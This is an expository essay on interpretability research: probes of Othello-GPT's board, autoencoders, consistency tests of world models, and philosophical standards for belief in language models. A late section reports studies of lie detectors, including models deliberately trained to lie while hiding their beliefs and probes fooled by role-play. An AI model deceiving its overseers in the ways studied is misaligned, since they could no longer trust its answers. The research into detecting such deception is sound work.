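A probe for "mine" only has to check whether m is positive. A probe for "black" has to accept (1, 1) and (−1, −1) but reject (−1, 1) and (1, −1). Each pair sums to (0, 0), so no linear probe can separate them, as with association and negation in the truth experiments. The colour depends on the product m × t. A nonlinear probe can compute this product, which is why Li's nonlinear probe succeeded and the linear one failed.

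The 75% accuracy is also about what a probe would get by recognising empty squares and guessing the colour of the discs on the others. Occupied squares are easy to identify because a disc never leaves the board, and roughly half the squares are empty on average over a game, which gives about ½ + ½ × ½ = 75%.

Nanda and colleagues edited the network's representation of the board by adding directions to its activations. When they changed a disc's owner this way, the network's predictions had 0.10 errors on average, about as few as with Li's more elaborate method. Adding the "empty" direction to erase a disc gave 0.02 errors. Their untrained baseline is less useful than Li's because its accuracy of 34–37% is well below the 61.8% from always choosing the most common state for each square.

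The choice of concept therefore decided whether the researchers found a direction. Nanda and colleagues call this the danger of "projecting our preconceptions". The rules are the same for both players, so with "mine" and "yours" the network can use the same calculation on every turn, even though black and white seem natural to a spectator. A failed linear probe for some other concept could likewise mean only that the network uses different concepts.

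The finding has held up in other networks. In *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023), Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu found that a linear probe works even on an Othello-GPT with a single layer. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025), Yuan and Søgaard trained seven language models, including versions of LLaMA 2 and Mistral, on Othello and report that the models learned very similar features of the board.

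### Can an autoencoder find the board?

Othello and chess also allow a direct test of dictionary learning, because researchers know what an autoencoder should find. In *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) trained more than 500 autoencoders for each of two networks, Othello-GPT and a chess network of the same design. The chess network had learned from 16 million human games and predicted a legal move 99.8% of the time.

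The researchers listed every combination of a piece and a square, such as "knight on f3", which gave 768 properties for chess and 128 for Othello. They then scored the autoencoders in two ways. Coverage finds the latent that best detects each property and averages these latents' F1 scores. Reconstruction uses 1,000 games to find latents that are right about a property at least 95% of the time when they fire, then predicts the boards of 1,000 other games from whichever of these latents are active. The table gives the best results.

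| | Chess, coverage | Chess, reconstruction | Othello, coverage | Othello, reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder, untrained network | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| Autoencoder, trained network | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Linear probe, trained network | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The autoencoders found most of the board without labels, but only in the trained networks. The difference between trained and random networks is much clearer here than in language, where their interpretability scores overlapped. But the linear probes show that the trained networks encode nearly the whole board, so the autoencoders' dictionaries are incomplete even in this simple setting.

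The gap between coverage and reconstruction suggests that few latents match a property exactly. Suppose three latents each fire in a different third of the positions with a knight on f3, and never in other positions. Each has a precision P of 1 (it is always right when it fires) and a recall R of ⅓ (it catches a third of the cases), so its F1 score is

2PR/(P + R) = (2 × 1 × ⅓)/(1 + ⅓) = 0.5

The three latents detect every knight on f3 only in combination, so coverage for this property is 0.5 even though the reconstruction is perfect. Someone who looked for a single "knight on f3" latent would underestimate what the dictionary contains, because each latent on its own represents a narrower concept than is needed to describe the board.

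Some latents track more than the position of a piece. One fires when a rook threatens a queen, wherever the two pieces stand. Many others reflect only surface properties, such as particular tokens in the list of moves. The method relies on labels to match latents to pieces, so it doesn't show that researchers could discover an unknown board this way. Karvonen and colleagues recorded activations only just before white's move, when "white" and "mine" refer to the same pieces. Their scores don't measure whether the networks use the latents.

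### Many local rules

A network could compute the state of the board with one general procedure, as a short program does, or with a large collection of special cases. The 2024 post *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* presents evidence that Othello-GPT uses many independent rules, each for a small part of the board. One such rule might be that if black has just played C4, and D4 is white and E4 is black, then D4 turns black. The post does not rule out that the network also has a general procedure.

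A single-disc capture can involve any of 304 combinations of a playable square and a direction, and a program can handle all of them with one instruction. A transformer has no built-in way to reuse a rule for C4 on F6, because it treats the two squares as unrelated tokens. One commenter on the post therefore suggests that a bag of heuristics may be close to the best a transformer can do.

Zhang (2026) also found simple rules in a network that plays Othello on a smaller, 6 × 6 board. Zhang trained transcoders on the network and tried to predict each feature's activity with a decision tree built from simple facts about the game. In the first layer, 58.1% of the features matched their tree almost perfectly, with an F1 score above 0.99.

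A network can use local rules to compute a representation of the board. A complete set of correct rules would give the same board as a general procedure. But each rule can be missing or wrong independently of the others, so accuracy on common positions is weaker evidence of accuracy on rare ones than it would be with a general procedure.

Othello-GPT also seems to have more than one way to choose a move. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of the game, the correct set of legal moves often appeared at an earlier layer than the complete board. They suggest that simpler rules may be enough by then, because an empty square is more likely to be a legal move. But the network uses its internal board even in these positions, since editing that board changed the predictions, with 0.112 errors compared with 1.988 without the edit.

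At least one game-playing network does more than apply heuristics of this kind. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues found in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* that Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess engine, represents its best future moves and that its choice of move depends on these representations in some positions. Leela receives the board as input, so this is evidence that it looks ahead, but not that it keeps track of the board.

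### Valid turns on an impossible map

Legal moves are weak evidence that a network tracks the state of a game. Vafa and colleagues show this with an invented game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000, until all the columns are full. A program that picks columns at random and keeps no record of the game makes a legal move in more than 99% of states, because the columns are rarely full. One has to compare longer sequences of moves to detect that the program doesn't track the state.

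"Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model" introduces two tests of whether a network keeps a consistent model of a situation. The compression test takes two sequences that lead to the same state and checks whether the network allows the same continuations after both. A network counts as allowing a continuation if it gives every step a probability above 1%. The distinction test takes sequences that lead to different states and checks whether the network identifies which continuations are possible from one state but not the other.

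Vafa and colleagues applied the tests to transformers they trained on directions through Manhattan, using a street map with 4,580 intersections. Each training example gave a start, a destination and a list of turns. One transformer learned from shortest paths, another from shortest paths with street lengths randomly changed to imitate traffic, and a third from random walks. The first found a true shortest path for 97% of new trips. The table also includes Othello-GPT and a version that Li's team trained on championship games. The first two columns for Othello come from Li's experiments, which used a nonlinear probe and measured its accuracy per square.

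| Training data | Legal next step | Probe for the state | Compression | Distinction (recall) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Shortest paths with traffic | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Othello, championship games | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.00 | 0.27 |
| Othello, random games | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

The standard Othello-GPT passes both tests, which supports the conclusions Li and Nanda drew from it. The Manhattan networks do much worse than their legal turns and accurate probes would suggest.

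The researchers used routes from the network trained on random walks to draw the map it had learned. They added a false street only when a route couldn't be drawn with real ones. The map had streets that passed over other streets and streets labelled north-west that ran east. The researchers then drew a second map from correct routes, after adding random mistakes to the same share of them as the network had got wrong. This map was much closer to the real one, so the network's errors were not just occasional slips.

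They also forced detours by replacing some of a network's turns with the valid turn it had assigned the lowest probability. With a 1% chance of a detour at each turn, the network trained on shortest paths completed 66% of its trips, down from 99%. With a 10% chance, it completed 6%. The network trained on random walks still completed 93% of its trips when half of its turns were detours.

The compression test is strict, because a pair of routes fails if even one of 30 sampled continuations contains a step that the network does not allow after the other route. If each continuation has 50 turns, there are 1,500 chances to fail, so a discrepancy at one turn in 2,000 would make about half the pairs fail. When Vafa and colleagues compared only the next turn, the network trained on random walks scored 100%. Its compression score of 0.50 therefore shows that it is inconsistent over long routes, not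 that it confuses half the intersections in Manhattan.

Networks trained on random data recovered more structure in both settings. In MIT's *Despite its impressive output, generative AI doesn’t have a coherent understanding*, Vafa explains that random Othello players also make the bad moves that champions avoid, so the network is trained on the full set of possible moves. Quantity might also matter, because the random sets were larger. The random Othello set had 20 million games, while the championship set had about 112,000. But the shortest-path set with traffic was about ten times the size of the one without and gave no better compression, which suggests that variety matters more.

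Large language models had similar difficulties with logic puzzles. GPT-4 solved every puzzle about seating three people when the clues determined the answer. But when two sets of clues allowed the same arrangements, it often gave different answers about whether a further clue was possible. Its compression score was 0.21, and the best of the eight models, all from 2024 or earlier, scored 0.53.

Later work suggests that these failures depend partly on the network's design and training. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reports a rerun of the Manhattan experiment in which adding layers improved the results substantially, but widening them hardly helped. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) reports that training a network to predict several tokens ahead improved compression but slightly reduced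 precision on the distinction test. An additional training method improved compression further without this loss of precision.

### Readable and used, but inconsistent

A network can represent and use its location, yet still be inconsistent. For example, suppose a network encodes the current intersection perfectly and scores each turn 4 if a street exists in that direction and −4 if not. Suppose it has also learned that shortest paths never double back, so it subtracts 6 from the score for reversing direction. At one intersection, streets lead north, east and south.

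If the traveller arrives from the west, the turns north, east and south each score 4, and softmax gives each a probability of about one third. If the traveller arrives from the south, going back south scores 4 − 6 = −2, which gives it a probability of about 0.1%. The network allows a continuation after one route but not after the other, so it fails the compression test. A probe would still read the intersection correctly, and editing the location would still change the predicted turns. Each experiment examines only one of the influences on the prediction, and consistency depends on all of those influences.

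This may be part of what happens in Manhattan. Vafa and colleagues found that the network trained on shortest paths did worse on compression at intersections with more two-way streets, where it is possible to turn back. If so, some of its failures occur because it correctly learned that shortest paths don't turn back, not because its map is wrong. This explanation doesn't apply to the network trained on random walks.

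Accuracy per square can also hide inconsistency. If errors on different squares were independent, a probe with 99.6% accuracy would get all 64 squares right on 0.996⁶⁴, or about 77%, of boards. Li's probe, which reached 90.6% for the championship network, would do so on about 0.2% of boards. Errors probably cluster, so the true figures may be higher, but one wrong disc can make an illegal move look legal.

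All of these networks have a world model in the weakest sense, in which activations encode some facts about the state. The evidence for the Manhattan networks hardly goes further, because nobody has edited the locations they encode to test whether the networks use them. Othello-GPT trained on random games comes close to the strongest sense, which requires consistent updating and use in prediction. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) treats it as a compelling example of a network that updates its representation as the world changes. However, Othello-GPT cannot update the board one move at a time, because a game can last 60 moves and the network has only eight layers.

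### Orbits without gravity

A network might track a state well enough for the task it learned but fail to use it for new tasks. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, test for this with an "inductive bias probe". They fine-tune a network on many small artificial datasets in which the right output depends only on the true state, then check its outputs on new inputs. If the network has learned the state, it should give the same output for inputs in the same state and often give different outputs for inputs in different states.

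Their main example comes from physics. They trained a transformer on the positions of planets in simulated solar systems, and it predicted orbits accurately even in systems it had not seen. They then fine-tuned it to output the gravitational force on a planet at each point. Newton's law gives this force as

F = GMm/r²

where G is a constant, M and m are the masses of the sun and the planet, and r is the distance between them. The network's predictions of the force were poor. When the researchers searched for a formula that fitted them, they got laws that made no physical sense and that changed with the part of the data they used.

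The researchers compare the network to Kepler, who described orbits as ellipses before Newton explained them. In their simulation the planets do not affect one another, so a network that has learned the geometry of ellipses can predict orbits without a concept of force. A planet's mass also has almost no effect on its orbit, so encoding it would barely improve the network's predictions. But along a single orbit the mass is constant, and the force still points towards the sun and weakens with the square of the distance. The network's failure to extend that pattern is good evidence that it did not organise its predictions around Newton's law.

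On Othello, the networks treated boards with the same legal next moves as identical, even when the discs differed. Yet Othello-GPT scored near-perfectly on the distinction test, which includes boards that differ only in what becomes possible later. The two results are compatible if a network encodes the whole board but fine-tuning relies most readily on the set of legal moves, which the original training rewarded.

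The inductive bias probe doesn't depend on how the network encodes the state, so it makes no difference whether researchers label discs "black" or "mine". But its results depend on the fine-tuning as well as on the network, and a poor score does not show that the network does not encode the state. Still, Vafa, Chang and colleagues found that networks with better scores also did better when fine-tuned for new tasks that depend on the state.

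## Does this evidence amount to belief or understanding?

Most of the results so far invite the same inference:

1. The network has a state that covaries with a fact.
2. The covariation extends to cases that played no part in finding the state.
3. The network uses the state to produce its output.
4. Therefore, the network represents the fact.

Researchers have good evidence for all three premises in the case of Othello-GPT trained on random games. The evidence that truth directions generalise and that networks use them is mixed. Even so, someone could accept the premises and reject the conclusion, or accept the conclusion and still deny that the network believes or understands anything. Some people who take either position expect further experiments to support them, while others would only describe the same results in different words.

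### From covariation to representation

Informational theories of representation hold that a state represents something mainly by covarying with it. Smoke carries information about fire in this way, as a thermometer does about temperature. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) argues that if mental representation consists in carrying information, nothing special prevents a language model from representing the world. On this view, probes bear directly on whether it does, because they measure such information.

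Covariation is easy to get, though. The philosophers Pierre Beckmann and Matthieu Queloz, in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, discuss the objection that any model that compresses data efficiently will have internal variables that correlate with whatever produced the data. Most philosophical accounts of representation therefore require more than covariation. Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, draws on a theory by Shea, who requires the correlation to hold for a single underlying reason and to help explain how the system succeeds at its task. Harding treats a probe's success on unseen inputs as the sign of such a reason, so generalisation is part of the definition. Accounts based on structural correspondence also require relations among the states to match relations among the things they represent.

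Harding proposes three criteria for saying that activations represent a property Z, namely information, use and the possibility of misrepresentation. She measures information as

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h)

where H(Z) is the uncertainty about the property before one sees the activation h, and H(Z | h) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. A probe's expected loss cannot be lower than the remaining uncertainty, so it sets a minimum for the information. If half of the statements are true, H(Z) is 1 bit, and a probe with a loss of 0.3 bits shows that the activations carry at least 0.7 bits about truth.

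To show that a model uses information about a property, researchers have to remove that information, leave other properties almost unchanged, and find that the output gets worse in the expected way. For example, after "the man with the children", a model might give "is" a probability of 99% and "are" 1%. If the intervention changes both to 50%, the model was using the subject's number. If the model instead gives 99% to "was" and 1% to "were", its predictions may be worse, but it still distinguishes singular from plural. By this standard, Marks and Tegmark's steering is incomplete evidence that models use truth, because steering along a direction for probable text had much of the same effect.

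The misrepresentation criterion requires that the activations can represent the property incorrectly. In Harding's hypothetical example, BERT classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher suspects that it has represented "waltzes" as a verb. If so, changing the activation until probes classify the word as a noun, while keeping the other properties it represents the same, should make BERT more likely to classify the sentence as grammatical.

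*Representation in large language models* (2025) rejects Harding's criterion that a test for representation must include misrepresentation. Harding wants it because misrepresentation would explain a system's failures, as representation explains its successes. The paper argues that neither explains anything alone, so the test need not mention error. The two sides disagree about what the word "representation" should require, but they could both run the experiment on BERT and agree about the result.

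### Would a text predictor need beliefs?

Some sceptics think that a language model could not have beliefs, whatever information its activations contain. Levinstein and Herrmann quote Murray Shanahan, who argued in 2022 that a model of which words follow others cannot be sensitive to whether those words are true. In his view, such a model may contain knowledge as an encyclopedia does, but saying that Wikipedia "knew" Burundi was south of Rwanda is a figure of speech.

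Levinstein and Herrmann reply that this confuses a system's goal with the means of reaching it. An investor may care only about profit, but her beliefs about companies help her make it. Similarly, distinguishing true from false statements could help a network predict the next token, and Ravfogel and colleagues later described one way it might do so. The reply doesn't show that any language model has beliefs. Levinstein and Herrmann cite evolutionary models in which organisms do better by misperceiving their situation, or by not learning about it at all, and conclude that the question is largely empirical.

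This seems right, but it does not fully answer the comparison with an encyclopedia. A printed sentence about Burundi does not affect the rest of the encyclopedia. If a network's representation of the same fact affects its answers to many different questions, the comparison fails. Much therefore depends on evidence that the network uses its representations in this way.

### Four standards for belief

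*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes that, to count as belief-like, an internal state should be accurate, coherent, uniform across topics, and used by the network. A state can meet each standard to a greater or lesser degree. Herrmann and Levinstein look inside the network partly because the usual ways of measuring belief fail for language models. Economists can infer what people believe from the bets they accept, but a language model cannot receive a payout and may have no desire for one.

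Accuracy matters because true beliefs are supposed to explain why the network succeeds. Levinstein and Herrmann's version of Azaria and Mitchell's classifier correctly labelled 69–97% of statements on held-out topics, depending on the topic and layer. Accuracy was highest for capitals, which overlap with the cities in the training data. The evidence therefore meets the accuracy standard reasonably well for simple facts. However, researchers can only score statements whose truth is settled, which excludes claims such as "Keynesian economics is broadly correct". For settled statements, being true largely coincides with being commonly believed or easy to verify online.

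A coherent state is logically consistent and does not change when a statement is reworded. If it marks "the cup is to the right of the dog" as true, it should also mark "the dog is to the left of the cup" as true. Contrast-consistent search (CCS) trains probes for one kind of coherence, between a statement and its negation. Levinstein and Herrmann trained CCS probes on LLaMA 30B with statements about science and companies. The loss fell almost to zero, but accuracy was only 50–57%, where 50% is the lowest possible score. In the last layer, one probe's output averaged 0.968 for plain statements and 0.035 for negated ones. These averages sum to 1.003, so on average the probe was almost perfectly consistent, but it had learned to detect negation instead of truth. A probe can therefore be coherent without tracking truth, although probes trained on labeled plain and negated statements have since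 found directions that are both accurate and consistent under negation.

Uniformity requires that the same method of reading off truth work for every subject. The evidence for this is mixed. In experiments by Ying and colleagues, probes transferred well between several kinds of truth but failed on answers changed to please a user. Herrmann and Levinstein treat uniformity as a practical requirement, because we could hardly use a representation if we had to look for it in a new place for every sentence. A method that predicted where to look could restore uniformity without changing the network. They also accept that a network that tracked truth in different ways for different subjects would have beliefs in some sense. Failures of transfer are therefore evidence about how a network is organised, but how much they count against belief depends partly on the purpose for which we use the word "belief".

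The standard of use requires the network to rely on the state as one relies on a belief. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine a prompt that says it is raining and offers an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. If researchers push the activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsity, a model that meets this standard should choose the newspaper. Marks and Tegmark's steering comes closest to this test, but it changed only true/false labels, not a choice such as what to take outside. A general test is also hard to design because what a believer does depends on its aims. For example, honest speakers and liars both do better with true beliefs, but they say different things.

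Levinstein and Herrmann give an example of information that its source does not use. Suppose your uncle is always wrong about share prices, and you make good forecasts by reversing his advice. He does not believe your forecasts, and he still buys shares based on his own. A probe might likewise turn a network's activations into correct labels that the network does not use to produce its answers.

### When the probe and the answer disagree

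If a truth probe reads the beliefs behind a model's answers, the model might be lying when it confidently gives an answer that the probe confidently contradicts. *Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) examined how often such disagreements occur in two older models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J. It compared the answer each model rated more probable with the output of a linear probe on the model's last layer. The questions came from web searches (BoolQ), science exams (SciQ) and a collection of true and false claims (CREAK).

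| Questions and model | Accuracy of the model's answer | Accuracy of the probe | Accuracy of both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ, GPT2-XL | 61.8% | 62.9% | no gain |
| BoolQ, GPT-J | 61.8% | 62.5% | 62.7% |
| SciQ, GPT2-XL | 76.1% | 78.8% | 79.7% |
| SciQ, GPT-J | 84.1% | 88.6% | 90.5% |
| CREAK, GPT2-XL | 51.1% | 63.5% | no gain |
| CREAK, GPT-J | 50.4% | 71.0% | 71.3% |

The probes were more accurate than the models' own answers in every case, but seldom because the model was confidently wrong while the probe was confidently right. Liu and colleagues call this "deception", without claiming that the models intend anything. They found a significant number of such cases only on CREAK, where the probes also made many errors and the models' answers were hardly better than guesses. They think a better prompt would probably change the CREAK results substantially.

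In many other disagreements, the model gave a confident wrong answer while the probe was unsure, which the researchers call confabulation. The probes' confidence matched their accuracy better than the models' did, which accounts for much of the probes' advantage. Unlike the models, the probes had also been trained on labelled examples. After the researchers fine-tuned GPT2-XL on correct answers, it answered more accurately overall than a probe on the original model, although the probe was still slightly more accurate on BoolQ.

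The remaining disagreements reflect different strengths. To exploit these, Liu and colleagues took a weighted average of the two probabilities:

p = λ p_probe + (1 − λ) p_model

Suppose the probe gives the right answer a probability of 0.45 and the model gives it 0.9. Weighting them equally (λ = 0.5) gives an average of 0.675, which corrects the probe's mistake. The average was more accurate than the probe alone in four of the six cases, so the models' answers must depend partly on information that the probe misses. This is evidence against treating the probe's output as what the model "really" believes. Information about truth evidently reaches the answer by more than one route, and an answer that contradicts the probe need not be a lie. The results might differ for newer models, or for probes on earlier layers that are better placed to detect the information the model uses.

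A better test would use models known to believe one thing and say another. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) tried to build such a test for AISI's work on lie detectors. The 13 models trained to lie write out their reasoning before they answer. Cooney checked their hidden beliefs in that reasoning and confirmed that the beliefs carried over to new tasks. The two activation probes and a detector based on output probabilities all did much worse on these models than on models prompted to lie. A detector that used the written reasoning had a balanced accuracy of 0.82, but it had an advantage because the models were selected for having readable beliefs. Cooney concludes that current detectors cannot support confident claims about what a model believes.

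The study identifies beliefs by what a model writes and how it behaves on other tasks, whereas Herrmann and Levinstein look for an internal state that marks sentences as true or false. A model could meet the study's criterion without having such a state. When a probe fails on one of Cooney's models, the probe may have missed the state, or the model may not have one.

Role-play makes it less clear whose beliefs a probe should detect. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) collected 8,916 responses from three models playing characters whose beliefs contradict the facts, such as a conspiracy theorist. Many of the eight published probes they tested failed, particularly at separating correct from incorrect answers given in the same role. A human actor keeps his own beliefs while playing such a part. To find out whether a network keeps a comparable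 record of the facts, researchers would need to train probes on data in which truth and the character's opinions vary independently.

### Do states learned from text refer to the world?

Even a state that met all these standards might be about text rather than the world. Bender and Koller's octopus is one version of this grounding objection, and Ruyant's *What do Large Language Models Represent?* gives another. Ruyant argues that language models represent a class of appropriate linguistic production, which their makers have constructed, and do not directly represent the world. He also argues that people mostly use the models to generate fictitious members of that class.

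Suppose that fine-tuning a network on false documents, as Slocum and colleagues did, causes a truth probe to rate the claim that cakes bake at 450°F as true. One could say that the network now misrepresents baking, but Ruyant could say that it correctly represents what such texts contain. Both descriptions fit the same activations, so another probe on the same network would not show which is right.

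Harding describes several replies. Piantadosi and Hill, and Pavlick, suggest that a state gets its content from its role among other states, just as the concept "bachelor" depends on its links to "man" and "unmarried". These links might fit the world without being about it, so Pavlick adds a causal theory of what the states refer to. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that a model's words can refer because the model belongs to the right sort of linguistic community.

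Mollo and Millière hold that grounding requires the network's task to involve the world, and that training on human feedback can provide such a task. If people reward a model for giving oven temperatures that work, one of its states could acquire the function of tracking those temperatures, and a wrong answer of 450°F would then be an error about ovens. On this view, grounding depends on a model's training history, which researchers can investigate, but not by examining activations alone.

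Mollo and Millière do not claim that grounded models understand language. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) therefore asks what grounding achieves if it is not evidence of understanding. One answer is that we have to know what a state is about before we can call it right or wrong.

Harding sets the grounding problem aside by defining representation relative to a chosen task. The intervention results matter whether or not models can represent the world. We still have to find out which features of the world they represent or, if they can't represent it, explain why treating their activations as representations helps us predict and change what they do.

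### Understanding in degrees

Beckmann and Queloz take understanding to be a grasp of connections and distinguish three levels of it, rather than giving a single verdict on whether language models understand. Conceptual understanding connects different appearances of one thing, as the Golden Gate Bridge feature connects the bridge's names and photographs. State-of-the-world understanding connects features into facts and can track changes in them, as Othello-GPT tracks the board. Principled understanding replaces many separate facts with a rule that unifies them.

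They cite grokking as an indication that training can produce such a rule. In grokking, a network that has long seemed only to memorise its training examples suddenly begins to handle new ones, and it usually becomes simpler inside at the same time. Because one model may use a rule for one task and memorised fragments for another, they ask which mechanism performs a given task.

An anonymous reviewer raised a good objection to Beckmann and Queloz's view. A climate model may have no variable for jet streams, but a suitable classifier could still find them in its output. Nobody would say that the climate model understands jet streams, so the reviewer asked why we should say that Othello-GPT understands the board. Beckmann and Queloz reply that linear probes can read the board state from the network, that the board's layout appears there, and that editing this internal board changes the predicted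 moves.

These replies differ in strength. Some properties can be read linearly even from random networks. Beckmann and Queloz found that probe directions for neighbouring squares lie close together, but Li's team had seen a weaker version of this pattern with probes trained on random projections of the moves, and it remains unclear whether the network uses the arrangement. The edits are much better evidence that the network uses the board. A sceptic could accept them and still not call the result understanding, because changing the winds that make up a jet stream would also change a climate model's forecast.

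Experiments can settle other parts of the dispute. Whether a network has found a unifying principle depends partly on how it handles new cases. The network that predicted orbits without recovering Newton's law did badly on that test, but a different network might pass. Neither result would be decisive for a philosopher who thinks that understanding belongs to the practice of giving and assessing reasons. That philosopher would look at how a system takes part in the practice, including whether it can defend a claim and withdraw it when someone shows that it is wrong.
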